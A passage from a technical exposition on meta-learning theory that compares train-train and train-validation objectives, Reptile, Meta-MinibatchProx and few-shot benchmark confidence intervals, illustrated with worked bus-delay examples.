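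Sometimes the structure of the algorithm and the loss makes the extra example unnecessary. With one journey per route, the bus company can estimate the total variance of 5 but can't split it into variation between routes and variation within them. If all the distributions are normal, a split of 1 between and 4 within gives the same distribution of data as a split of 4 between and 1 within. The best $w$ for one journey is 0.2 with the first split and 0.8 with the second. With two journeys per route, the company can find the split from their covariance. It can then calculate the transfer risk of any $h$ and $w$ for four journeys, or for sixteen, because the expected squared error of the prediction $(1-w)h+w\bar y$ depends only on the mean, the variance and that covariance. An algorithm that is not linear in the data has no such formula in general.

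### A representation from $k+2$ examples

*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact minimum number of examples per task needed for meta-learning in one standard setting. A shared linear representation $h$ reduces each input from $d$ numbers to $k$. Each task has its own half-space classifier, which divides the $k$-dimensional space with a flat boundary and labels one side positive. The paper makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, but its main result assumes the realisable case, in which some $h$ allows a perfect classifier for every task.

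With $k+1$ examples per task, meta-learning is impossible in this setting because practically every candidate $h$ fits every dataset perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another. When $k=1$, for example, $h$ places every input on a line, and a boundary can separate two examples with different labels unless $h$ places them at the same point. The same holds for $k+1$ points in $k$ dimensions. An additional assumption, such as a wide gap between positive and negative examples, could make meta-learning possible.

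One more example makes a misfit possible. On a line, no single boundary can separate a negative example from positive ones on either side of it. The right $h$ never produces such an arrangement, but a wrong one sometimes does. The paper's method picks the representation that leaves the fewest datasets impossible to fit. In the realisable case it succeeds with $k+2$ examples from each of

$$T=dk^2\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2}$$

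tasks, where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept.

This is surprising because $k+2$ examples are far too few to estimate how well any candidate works on a task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues explain it with a simpler case, in which $h$ gives each input a score, each task has its own threshold, and inputs that score above the threshold are always positive. Fixing the direction in this way reduces the number of examples needed by one, to two per task. Suppose $h$ scores emails for urgency, and people differ in how urgent an email must be before they want an alert. When a person wanted an alert for only one of two emails, $h$ passes if it scores that email higher. If they wanted alerts for both or neither, $h$ passes automatically.

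A single pass is weak evidence that $h$ is good. If people want alerts for half their emails, a useless $h$ that scores emails at random passes three-quarters of the time. Over thousands of people, however, the failure rate can be measured precisely, and it limits the error. The paper proves that if the best threshold for a person still gets a fraction $e$ of emails wrong, $h$ fails on at least $e^2$ of that person's pairs. The useless $h$ attains this minimum, with $e=\frac12$ and failures on a quarter of pairs. A failure rate of 1% over all people therefore means an average error of at most 10%.

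For larger $k$, the proof uses a much larger hypothetical dataset from the same task. If $h$ is poor, a large enough dataset will very probably be impossible to fit. By a classical theorem, some $k+2$ of its points are then impossible to fit on their own, and a random choice of $k+2$ points will occasionally select them. With $k=2$ and a dataset of 50 points, the chance of this is only guaranteed to be at least 1 in 230,300. Many tasks are needed to make up for such small probabilities, so the number of tasks in the guarantee grows exponentially with $k$.

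Counting failures can still favour a representation with higher error. Suppose again that people want alerts for half their emails. One representation puts the middle fifth of emails, half of them wanted, in random order and ranks the rest perfectly. Its error is 10%, and it fails on 1% of pairs. Another makes fewer but worse mistakes, putting 5% of all emails, all of them wanted, below every unwanted one. Its error is 5%, but it fails on 5% of pairs.

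In the realisable case this does no harm, because a perfect representation has no failures and any representation with very few failures must have a low error. If no representation is perfect, the method is no longer justified. Aliakbarpour and colleagues then use on the order of $k\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task, which is enough to measure each candidate's error.

Their result concerns Baxter's criterion, which scores $h$ by the best classifier available for each task, so it doesn't contradict the argument about $n+1$ examples. Someone with a new task still needs roughly $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples to find a good classifier. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is about 4,000, ignoring constants, compared with the 12 per task that suffice for learning $h$. If every new task comes with only 12 examples, even a perfect representation may have a high transfer risk.

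### Measuring a fixed algorithm

Measuring the transfer risk of one algorithm is much easier than finding the best one, provided that there are fresh tasks with $n+1$ examples each. One trains the algorithm on $n$ examples from a task, tests it on the spare one, and records the loss. Each loss is an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk, and losses from independently drawn tasks are independent. If they lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that their average over $T$ tasks is within $\epsilon$ of the transfer risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

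$$T\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 tasks, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. These numbers hold for any environment and any dataset size, but only if the algorithm was chosen without looking at these tasks.

Using several test examples per task makes the estimate more precise, up to a point. Suppose an algorithm errs 20% of the time on average, and its error rate after training varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the estimate is 4 points with one test example per task and 1.4 points with 15. Even with unlimited test examples it would be 1 point, because the 100 tasks are themselves a sample, and only adding tasks could reduce it further.

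A precise average also provides little information about performance on the next task. A hospital may know that its algorithm averages 80% accuracy on new diseases, yet be unable to determine from ten patients how accurate it is on the latest disease. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro and colleagues (2024) tested existing ways of estimating accuracy on individual few-shot tasks and found that none was reliable. The estimates were still informative enough to help choose between learners for a given task.

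### Test episodes that share classes

Few-shot benchmarks usually report average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of episodes, each a single few-shot task. The usual 95% confidence interval is this average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across the $T$ episodes. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this formula requires the episodes to be independent draws from the environment, and in most benchmarks they aren't.

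The popular benchmark miniImageNet has only 20 test classes. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of them, so researchers never run short of episodes. But two random 5-way episodes share at least one class about 81% of the time, and each class appears in a quarter of all episodes. If one of the 20 is unusually hard, it lowers the average accuracy no matter how many episodes researchers run.

Suppose accuracy depends only on the class and varies between classes with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 600 episodes from 20 classes, the usual formula gives a margin of about 0.3 points. But the average over a random set of 20 classes has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the margin for the wider population of classes should be about 4.4 points. Running 20,000 episodes would shrink the first margin but not the second.

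Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured how this affects comparisons between methods. They took two trained few-shot learners whose accuracies over 120 test classes differed by half a percentage point, and drew 20 of those classes at random 100 times. Each time they evaluated both learners on 20,000 episodes, enough that the random choice of episodes had very little effect on the results. The worse learner came out ahead in 15% of the draws. In another 25%, the better learner led by more than a point, at least twice its true advantage. In a second experiment, with 552 classes to draw from, the ranking was wrong in 20% of draws with 20 test classes and in none with 160.

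Episodes reuse images as well as classes. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the usual confidence intervals with ones from episodes that never use the same image twice. One of their datasets, a collection of textures, has 840 test images. A 5-way episode with five support and 15 query images per class uses 100 images, so 600 episodes use each image about 71 times on average. Without reuse, the dataset allows at most eight episodes. For one method, avoiding reuse increased the margin from 0.52 to 4.50 points.

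Both intervals are correct, but the narrow one shows how much the result would vary with new episodes from the same images, while the wide one is meant to show how much it would vary with new images. For very large datasets, the interval meant to cover new images can be the narrower of the two. A collection of 7.7 million drawings allows far more than 600 episodes without reusing any drawing, and sampling this way reduced the margin from 0.66 to 0.36 for the same method.

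Even the wider intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about new classes. The procedure of Lafargue and colleagues discards images after use but can draw the same class repeatedly, so the episodes still share classes.

They recommend testing both methods on the same episodes and analysing the differences, since episodes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. In one comparison, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.675. If their variances were equal, pairing would cut the variance of the difference to about a third of its unpaired value. When images were not reused, separate intervals were conclusive in 57 of 135 comparisons and paired tests in 94. In one case, the paired test reversed the conclusion drawn from the usual intervals. Pairing removes the noise caused by varying episode difficulty, but a sample of 20 classes may still be unrepresentative. Setlur and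 colleagues gave both learners the same 20 classes in each draw, and the ranking was still wrong in 15% of draws.

Some recent benchmarks for agents and robots deal with dependence between episodes by resampling whole groups of related episodes. *VLA-Retain* (2026), which evaluates robot-control models, sorts its episodes into 40 task families, each with one original task and its altered versions. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws 40 families at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes in each, and recalculates the results. The interval then reflects the number of families instead of the much larger number of episodes. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also resamples whole tasks, because repeated attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment.

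Few-shot classification episodes don't divide neatly into groups, because each one mixes several classes. One could instead resample the test classes and build new episodes from each resampled set. With 20 classes, the resulting interval would usually be wide, and narrowing it would take more classes.

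## Surrogate one: training error averaged over the observed tasks

Scoring an algorithm that trains on $n$ examples takes one more example from the same task, and a meta-sample with $n$ examples per task doesn't contain it. The simplest surrogate gets by without the extra example by reusing the ones the algorithm has already seen. For each observed task, one trains the inner algorithm on the whole dataset $Z_t$, measures the predictor's average loss on that same dataset, and then averages over the $T$ tasks:

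$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat R_{Z_t}\big(A(Z_t)\big).$$

This is the train-train objective, a name that follows Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* Older theory has other names for it. Denevi and colleagues, in their 2018 work on a common mean, write that earlier theoretical studies minimised either the "average multitask empirical error", which is the formula above, or the "future empirical risk". The latter is the expected value of the same quantity over new tasks and new datasets:

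$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu^n}\;\hat R_Z\big(A(Z)\big).$$

The future empirical risk is an average over new tasks, but the error on each is still training error. Its formula differs from that of the transfer risk only in having $\hat R_Z$ in place of $R_\mu$. As $T$ grows, the train-train objective of a fixed algorithm approaches the future empirical risk, which may be far from the transfer risk.

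### Why more tasks don't remove the bias

If each coin from the previous section is flipped once, an algorithm that predicts a repeat of that flip is always right about it, so its train-train error is zero whether the coins are fair or fixed. If they are fair, its transfer risk is 0.5. "Always predict heads" has the same transfer risk on fair coins, but its train-train error is about 0.5 because it ignores the data. Any algorithm flexible enough to memorise its dataset also has zero train-train error, however many tasks are observed.

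The bus example shows the size of the bias. The algorithm predicts $(1-w)h+w\bar y$ on each route, which misses the average of the recorded delays by $(1-w)(h-\bar y)$. The training error on one route is therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y)^2+(1-w)^2(\bar y-h)^2.$$

The first term averages $4(1-1/n)$ instead of 4 because the recorded delays lie closer to their own average than to the route's true average. In the second term, $\bar y$ varies across routes and datasets with variance $1+4/n$. The future empirical risk is

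$$4\left(1-\frac1n\right)+(1-w)^2\left(1+(5-h)^2+\frac4n\right).$$

With $h=5$ and four journeys per route, it compares with the transfer risk as follows:

| $w$ | Future empirical risk | Transfer risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4.125 | 4.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3.125 | 4.625 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The future empirical risk falls until $w=1$, where the algorithm ignores $h$ and learns each route separately. The empirical risk there is 3, which is below the noise variance of 4, the lower bound on any predictor's risk on new journeys.

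The difference between the two risks is exactly $8w/n$. Each recorded journey has a weight of $w/n$ in the prediction and pulls the prediction towards its own delay, so the prediction looks more accurate on that journey than it would on a new one. The difference doesn't depend on the number of tasks. It doesn't depend on $h$ either, so for any fixed $w$ below 1, minimising the surrogate gives $h=5$, the same as minimising the transfer risk. With ten observed routes, the surrogate sets $h$ to the average of the forty recorded delays. The surrogate therefore chooses $h$ well but $w$ badly.

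With an estimate of the noise variance, the company could add $8w/n$ back and recover $w=\frac12$, but this correction would not carry over to a neural network.

The harm from choosing $w=1$ depends heavily on $n$. With one journey per route, $w=1$ gives zero training error but a transfer risk of 8, when 4.8 was achievable. With 16 journeys per route, its transfer risk is only 0.05 above the lowest achievable.

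### When the shared value is wrong too

The surrogate finds the right $h$ for the buses because its bias is the same for every $h$, but in other environments the bias can vary with $h$. Bai and colleagues prove that there is an environment of one-dimensional regression tasks in which, for every $n$ and every strength of regularisation, the train-train objective has its minimum at the wrong $h$. Minimising it there leaves the transfer risk above its lowest value, even with unlimited tasks.

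In a simpler case, each route has one recorded day, and each set of roadworks delays the bus by a fixed number of minutes, with no noise. Half the routes always have one set, which delays the bus by 2 minutes. The other half have no roadworks on half the days and two sets on the rest, and each set delays the bus by 4 minutes. The inner algorithm estimates the delay per set, $c$, by minimising $(y-xc)^2+(c-h)^2$, where $x$ is the number of sets that day and $y$ is the total delay.

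If the recorded day had no roadworks, the algorithm learns nothing and returns $c=h$. Its training error is zero for every $h$, because the predicted delay without roadworks is zero whatever the value of $c$. But a later day on that route may have two sets of roadworks, and the prediction then depends entirely on $h$. So the training error does not depend on $h$ in exactly the datasets where $h$ matters most. Minimising the future empirical risk gives $h\approx2.5$, with a transfer risk of 1.22, while the best choice is $h\approx3.6$, with a transfer risk of 0.40.

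The error arises because the routes with uninformative days also have the longer delays. If the length of the delay had nothing to do with how often roadworks occur, both objectives would give the average delay of 3 minutes. Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks that follow noiseless linear models.

*Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* applies the surrogate to a representation. Its meta-parameter is a matrix $D$ that sets how heavily the inner algorithm penalises weights in each direction. Making $D$ larger weakens the penalty everywhere and can only lower the training error, so unrestricted minimisation would remove the penalty, just as it leads to $w=1$ for the buses. The method therefore caps the trace of $D$, the sum of its diagonal entries, at $1/\lambda$. Minimisation then determines only how to divide a fixed total among directions, and $\lambda$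 must be chosen by other means.

The paper justifies the surrogate with a bound on the gap between training error and risk. The bound is larger for more expressive representations and shrinks as $n$ grows. The paper's guarantee on the excess transfer risk has terms proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and another proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. More tasks reduce only the $1/\sqrt T$ terms, so the $1/\sqrt n$ term remains. A different analysis might give a smaller remainder, but the bus example shows that a real remainder can exist.

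### Regularised training error around a shared vector

In 2019, Denevi and colleagues used a variant for biased regularisation that keeps the penalty in the score. With $v$ for a task's weights and $h$ for the shared vector, each dataset contributes the smallest regularised training error:

$$\mathcal L_Z(h)=\min_v\left\{\hat R_Z(v)+\frac\lambda2\|v-h\|^2\right\}.$$

The proxy for the transfer risk is the expected value of $\mathcal L_Z(h)$ over tasks and datasets. A low value means most datasets have a well-fitting predictor close to $h$.

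Even with the penalty included, the proxy is unsuitable for choosing $\lambda$. For the buses, if the penalty is on the same scale as the squared loss, the proxy's expected value is the earlier formula with $(1-w)$ in place of $(1-w)^2$. At $h=5$ and $n=4$, this value is 4 for $w=\frac12$ and 3 for $w=1$, so the minimum is still at no sharing. Denevi and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by validation in their experiments and used the proxy only to choose $h$.

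The link to transfer risk is an inequality. Suppose the inputs have length at most $R$ and the loss changes by at most $L$ when the prediction changes by 1, as holds for the absolute error with $L=1$. The inner algorithm starts at $h$, makes one pass of stochastic gradient descent over the dataset, and returns the average of the weight vectors it visits. Its transfer risk is then at most the proxy plus

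$$\frac{2R^2L^2(\ln n+1)}{\lambda n}.$$

Like $8w/n$, this term grows as the regularisation weakens and doesn't involve $h$ or $T$. With $\lambda$ fixed, lowering the proxy therefore lowers an upper bound on the transfer risk, though the $h$ that minimises the bound may not minimise the risk itself.

The proxy is also easy to minimise. It is convex in $h$, and the gradient of $\mathcal L_Z$ is $\lambda(h-v_h)$, where $v_h$ is the minimising vector. A gradient step moves $h$ part of the way towards the weights fitted to the latest dataset. Suppose $h$ starts at 0, $w=\frac12$, and the first bus route's recorded delays average 6 minutes. The fitted value is 3, and a step of one-tenth of the distance moves $h$ to 0.3. Over many routes $h$ drifts towards 5, where the upward and downward moves balance. Denevi and colleagues save computation by using the last vector from the inner algorithm's single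 pass instead of the exact $v_h$, and prove that the resulting error is small enough to preserve the guarantee. The method can discard each dataset after one pass, and its final $h$ is the average over all the steps.

Learning $h$ from data adds a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ to the kind of bound that holds for a fixed vector, which is proportional to the scatter of the tasks' best weights. For the couriers from the first section, with absolute error and ten deliveries each, the bound on the excess transfer risk is about

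$$3.3+\frac{43}{\sqrt T}\text{ minutes},$$

or 7.6 minutes after 100 couriers. The corresponding bound for $h=0$ is 23 minutes. These are pessimistic numbers, since a real algorithm would do far better than 7.6 minutes.

Denevi and colleagues also tested the method on a survey in which 180 people rated 20 personal computers. Each person was a task with eight training examples, and learning $h$ gave better predictions than fixing it at zero.

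### Reptile

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced a method for neural networks with nearly the same update. Reptile starts from the current initial parameters $\theta$, takes $k$ steps of gradient descent on one task to reach $\theta'$, and then moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\theta'-\theta).$$

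Reptile then repeats this with another task. It doesn't divide a task's data into support and query sets. It also has no penalty, so only the limited number of steps keeps $\theta'$ near $\theta$.

What Reptile minimises depends on $k$. With one step ($k=1$), it minimises the average loss of the starting network before any adaptation, which is ordinary joint training on all the tasks. Joint training can be useless, as Nichol and colleagues illustrate with tasks in which a network must learn a sine wave of random height and phase from ten points. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so joint training produces a network that outputs zero. Many networks output zero but few of them adapt quickly, and Reptile with more steps finds one that does.

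Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, give an exact answer for quadratic losses. With one parameter, let a task have the loss $\frac a2(\theta-c)^2$, where $c$ is the task's best value and $a$ its curvature. Then $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ cover a fraction $1-(1-\alpha a)^k$ of the distance to $c$, and on average Reptile descends the gradient of

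$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(1-(1-\alpha a)^k\big)(\theta-c)^2\right],$$

up to a constant factor. For example, suppose half the tasks have $c=0$ and $a=1$, and the other half have $c=10$ and $a=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the minimum is at 0.9 for one step, 2.9 for ten steps and 5.0 for a hundred. One step favours the tasks with steep losses, whereas many steps give every task's solution equal weight.

That limit agrees with an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile minimises the average squared distance from $\theta$ to each task's nearest solution. They warn readers to take it much less seriously than their other analysis, an expansion for small $\alpha k$. The expansion implies that Reptile approximately minimises

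$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta)-\frac{\alpha(k-1)}{4}\,\langle g,g'\rangle\right],$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients on two different batches of examples from the same task. If the two point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on one batch also reduces it on the other. So the second term favours starting points from which learning generalises within a task.

Reptile is less of a train-train method than it first appears. *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, 2023) describes it as approximately minimising the sum of the losses along the inner training path, each measured on the next batch before the network trains on it. If the batches don't overlap, each loss is measured on examples that are new to the network. In the 5-way Omniglot experiments of Nichol and colleagues, each task had 50 training images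 and the inner algorithm took five steps on batches of ten, exactly enough for one pass.

An experiment in "On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms" shows how much reusing images can matter. First-order MAML, a simplified form of MAML, updates the starting point with only the gradient from the final batch. When the batches cycled through the data, this method worked well for up to four steps. From the fifth step, the final batch contained images from earlier batches, and accuracy dropped. Changing the step size didn't help. Reptile showed no such drop, perhaps because it adds up the gradients from every step, including those on images it had not yet used.

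For general losses, Reptile may not minimise anything. Charles and Rush (2021), in *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, study federated averaging, in which several devices each train a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The update has the same form as Reptile's. They construct two loss functions for which, from some starting points, the model's parameters circle forever. Gradient descent with small steps can't do this, because each step lowers the loss and so it can't return to where it began. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general formula for "the objective of Reptile".

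The same partial step is also used in language-model training. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on a run of batches from one source, such as a single book, and then keep only a fraction of the resulting change. This often gave better average performance across sources than keeping all of it, particularly after long runs. But they average the model's scores without first adapting it to each source, so their aim is to limit forgetting, not to reduce transfer risk.

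### Meta-MinibatchProx

Meta-MinibatchProx does have an explicit objective. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Meta Learning via Minibatch Proximal Update*, minimise

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\min_{\theta_t}\left\{\hat R_{Z_t}(\theta_t)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta_t-\theta\|^2\right\}.$$

This is the regularised training error of Denevi and colleagues, averaged over observed tasks and extended to neural networks. The gradient has the same form, so each update moves $\theta$ towards the average of the fitted $\theta_t$. In practice the method only approximates each $\theta_t$, using 8 or 16 optimisation steps in the image experiments, which makes it much like Reptile with an added penalty.

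Mathematicians call the inner minimum a Moreau envelope. *Convergence of First-Order Algorithms for Meta-Learning with Moreau Envelopes* (2023) shows that first-order MAML also approximately minimises a sum of such envelopes. In the quadratic example above, the Meta-MinibatchProx objective has its minimum near 0.9 when $\lambda$ is very large and near 5 when $\lambda$ is very small, so weakening the penalty has a similar effect to taking more Reptile steps.

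Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand, at 0.1 for 5-way tasks on miniImageNet and 10 in their other image experiments. On 5-way one-shot tasks from miniImageNet, their method reached 48.5% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for Reptile and 46.2% for MAML, which holds out examples to score each task. On 20-way five-shot tasks, the figures were 33.6%, 28.7% and 18.3%. A biased surrogate can evidently produce a competitive starting point, although these methods differ in more than their objectives. Every 20-way test task used the same 20 classes, so the reported margin of error of 0.4 points doesn't apply to other classes.

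## Surrogate two: held-out error within each task

The train-train objective is biased because it tests each predictor on the examples that shaped it. Ordinary machine learning avoids this with a validation set, and one can do the same within each task. One splits the $n$ examples of task $t$ into a training part $Z_t^{(r)}$ of $r$ examples and a held-out part of $n-r$, trains the inner algorithm on the first and measures its error on the second. Averaging over tasks gives the train-validation objective:

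$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n-r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{n}\ell\big(A(Z_t^{(r)})(x_{t,i}),y_{t,i}\big).$$

Suppose a bus route has recorded delays of 7, 3, 6 and 8 minutes, with $h=5$, $w=\frac12$ and $r=2$. The first two delays average 5, the same as $h$, so the algorithm predicts 5. Its squared errors on the other two are 1 and 9, so the route contributes their average, 5, to the objective. Training and testing on all four delays would give 3.75.

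### Episodic training

Most few-shot methods minimise this objective on one task or a small batch of tasks at a time, which is called episodic training. Vinyals and colleagues introduced it for matching networks, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match", so a network that must learn new classes from one labelled image each should train on problems of that kind. Each episode uses a new few-shot task, and training adjusts the network to predict the query labels from the support set.

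Finn and colleagues train MAML the same way, so that the test error on each sampled task becomes the training error of meta-learning.

With some inner algorithms, there is little alternative to held-out error. *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a nearest-neighbour rule always classifies its own support set perfectly, so its training error is zero for every representation and there is nothing to minimise. A similar problem arises if gradient descent runs until the training error reaches a minimum. Small changes to the starting point then no longer affect that error, so its gradient with respect to the starting point is zero.

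### Why the objective is unbiased

Choose the algorithm $A$ before looking at any data. Draw a task $\mu$ from the environment and $n$ independent examples from the task. The predictor $A(Z^{(r)})$ depends only on the first $r$ examples. Given the task, a held-out example $(x_i,y_i)$ is independent of those, so for this predictor it is a fresh example, and its expected loss is the risk $R_\mu(A(Z^{(r)}))$. Averaging over training parts and tasks gives

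$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(A(Z^{(r)})(x_i),y_i\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu^r}\;R_\mu(A(Z))=\mathcal{E}_r(A).$$

Every term of the objective has this expectation, so their average does too, for any number of tasks and held-out examples. Bai and colleagues prove the result for linear regression with biased regularisation, but the argument works for any inner algorithm and loss.

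It does require that the predictor not depend on the held-out examples. But in the image experiments of Bai and colleagues, the network normalises each test image's features using the other test images. The measured accuracy therefore applies to images that arrive in batches, and could differ for a single image.

The examples must also be independent given the task, which rules out many time series. Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study tasks in which all the data come from one trajectory, and each state depends on the one before. They train on the start of the trajectory and test on a later stretch. Because of this dependence, their analysis uses the expected loss at each step given everything before it.

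### Trained on $r$ examples, used with $n$

The objective is an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk at $r$, but the algorithm will later train on all $n$ examples of a new task. Denevi and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that their real target is the risk at $n$.

For the buses with $n=4$, the two differ by

$$\mathcal{E}_r-\mathcal{E}_4=4w^2\left(\frac1r-\frac14\right).$$

So the objective overstates the transfer risk at four journeys, and does so more for large $w$. It therefore chooses a $w$ that relies too little on the route's own data. The best weight for $r$ journeys is $r/(r+4)$, and with unlimited routes the objective finds exactly that:

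| $r$ | Chosen $w$ | Value of the objective | Transfer risk with all four journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 4.80 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 4.56 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 4.57 | 4.51 |

The best choice for four journeys, $w=\frac12$, has a transfer risk of 4.50. The mismatch raises transfer risk by at most 0.18 here, compared with 0.5 for the train-train objective, which is minimized at $w=1$.

Denevi and colleagues scale the penalty in a way that removes this error for the buses. Their inner algorithm divides the sum of squared errors by $n$ even when it trains on only $r$ examples, so the penalty has more influence when $r$ is small. The weight becomes $w=r/(r+4\lambda)$. Minimizing the objective then gives $\lambda=1$ for every $r$, and with four journeys $w=\frac12$.

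Scaling is not always enough, because the best $h$ can also depend on the dataset size. Suppose that every day half the routes have one set of roadworks, which adds 2 minutes, and the other half have two sets, which add 4 minutes each, with no noise. The inner algorithm estimates the delay per set, $c$, by minimising the sum of squared errors plus $(c-h)^2$. With no training data it can only use $h$, and a given error in $c$ produces four times as much squared error on the routes with two sets, so the best $h$ is 3.6. With one day of data it is 2.8, and with four days 2.5, because the data reduces the effect of a poor $h$ faster on routes with two sets. An objective with $r=1$ will settle on 2.8 however many routes it includes.

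Denevi and colleagues describe a general environment of this type, in which tasks form clusters with different inputs and different average weights. Bai and colleagues show that the best $h$ is the same for every dataset size if the inputs have the same distribution in every task and the labels follow noiseless linear models. A shared representation can also be right at every dataset size. In *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*, Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021) consider tasks whose weight vectors all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. Their analysis allows the training tasks and the new tasks to have different numbers of examples.

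In few-shot classification the mismatch can be expensive. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, report that a prototypical network trained on 10-shot tasks was 9 percentage points less accurate on one-shot tasks than a network trained on one-shot tasks. A prototypical network represents each class by the average of its support examples and assigns a query to the nearest average. If examples of a class scatter around their mean with variance $s^2$, the difference between a query and its own class's average has variance

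$$\left(1+\frac1k\right)s^2,$$

which is $1.1s^2$ for ten shots and $2s^2$ for one. Cao and colleagues derive a lower bound on accuracy in which $k$ appears only through this factor. They argue that training with many shots puts more emphasis on moving the classes apart and less on reducing the scatter within them. When $k$ drops to one, the remaining scatter does more harm.

Training a separate network for every $k$ would avoid the problem but take much more compute. Cao and colleagues instead train one network and apply a linear transformation to its features. They compute this transformation from the training classes, keeping the directions in which class means differ a lot and examples within a class differ little.

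*Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) still states the matching rule strictly, requiring the same number of classes and of examples per class in training and evaluation. But matching doesn't always produce the best network. *Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2022) adds a penalty to MAML that makes it more robust, and finds that the penalty reduces the number of dimensions the features effectively use. Training with more shots than the test tasks have counteracts this. *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance* (2021) tests on tasks in which some classes have more examples than others. MAML and prototypical networks mostly did better on these tasks after training with equal class sizes than with random ones, though two other methods gained slightly from random sizes. Unbiasedness concerns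 the expected score of a fixed algorithm, but the network that training produces also depends on noise and on the optimiser.

### How many examples to hold out

Setting $r=n-1$ would minimise the mismatch for the buses if there were unlimited tasks, but it leaves only one held-out journey per route, so the score is noisy when there are few tasks.

The two effects can be added up if the company knows that $h$ should be 5 and all the distributions are normal. The $w$ that minimises the objective then varies around $r/(r+4)$ from one meta-sample to another, and this variation adds to the transfer risk at four journeys. The expected excess over 4.50 is:

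| $r$ | Expected excess | 20 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.180+0.85/(T-2)$ | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | $0.056+1.78/(T-2)$ | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 3 | $0.010+3.92/(T-2)$ | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The first number in each formula comes from the mismatch and the second from the noise. Training on one journey is best with up to 9 routes, on two with 10 to 49, and on three with 50 or more.

When the best $h$ is the same at every size and only $h$ is to be learned, there is no mismatch to weigh against the noise. For such an environment, Denevi and colleagues prove a bound on the excess transfer risk that increases with $r$, so they recommend $r=0$. The inner algorithm then returns $h$ itself, leaving all $n$ examples to test it. This is a sensible way to choose $h$ for the buses, but not $w$, which has no effect without training data. In their simulation of this environment, with 20 examples per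 task, $r=0$ did best. When they simulated two clusters of tasks with different inputs, the best $r$ was between the extremes.

Bai and colleagues used five-class tasks from miniImageNet with 30 images each, and tried three ways of splitting the images into training and held-out sets. Test tasks had 25 training images, so $r=25$ matched them, but it gave the lowest accuracy, 62.1%. Training on 15 images gave 63.6%, and training on 5 gave 63.9%. The order was the same on tieredImageNet. The differences are small, with margins of error of about one point, but they suggest that holding out more images helped at least as much as matching the number of training images in the test tasks.

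Denevi and colleagues note that held-out examples from one task are independent only given the task and its training part. If a route's single training journey was unusually late, the prediction will be too high for all three held-out journeys.

### Leave-one-out and repeated splits

A single split uses each example either for training or for testing. Leave-one-out trains on all but one of a task's examples, tests on the one left out, repeats this for every example and averages the errors. Each error is an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk with $n-1$ training examples, so their average is too.

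For the buses, leave-one-out converges to the same $w=\frac37$ as a single split with $r=3$. But with many routes, the variance of the chosen $w$ is about a third as large, as if the company had three times as many routes. With 100 routes, the expected excess falls from 0.05 to about 0.02, lower than for any single split. Leave-one-out requires training the inner algorithm $n$ times per task, which takes very little compute for an average but a lot for a large network.

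Averaging over fewer splits also helps. Bai and colleagues simulated linear regression tasks with 20 examples each, divided into four groups of five. They either trained on one group and tested on the other three, or trained on three and tested on the fourth, and averaged over the four choices of group. Both averages estimated the shared vector better than a single split did.

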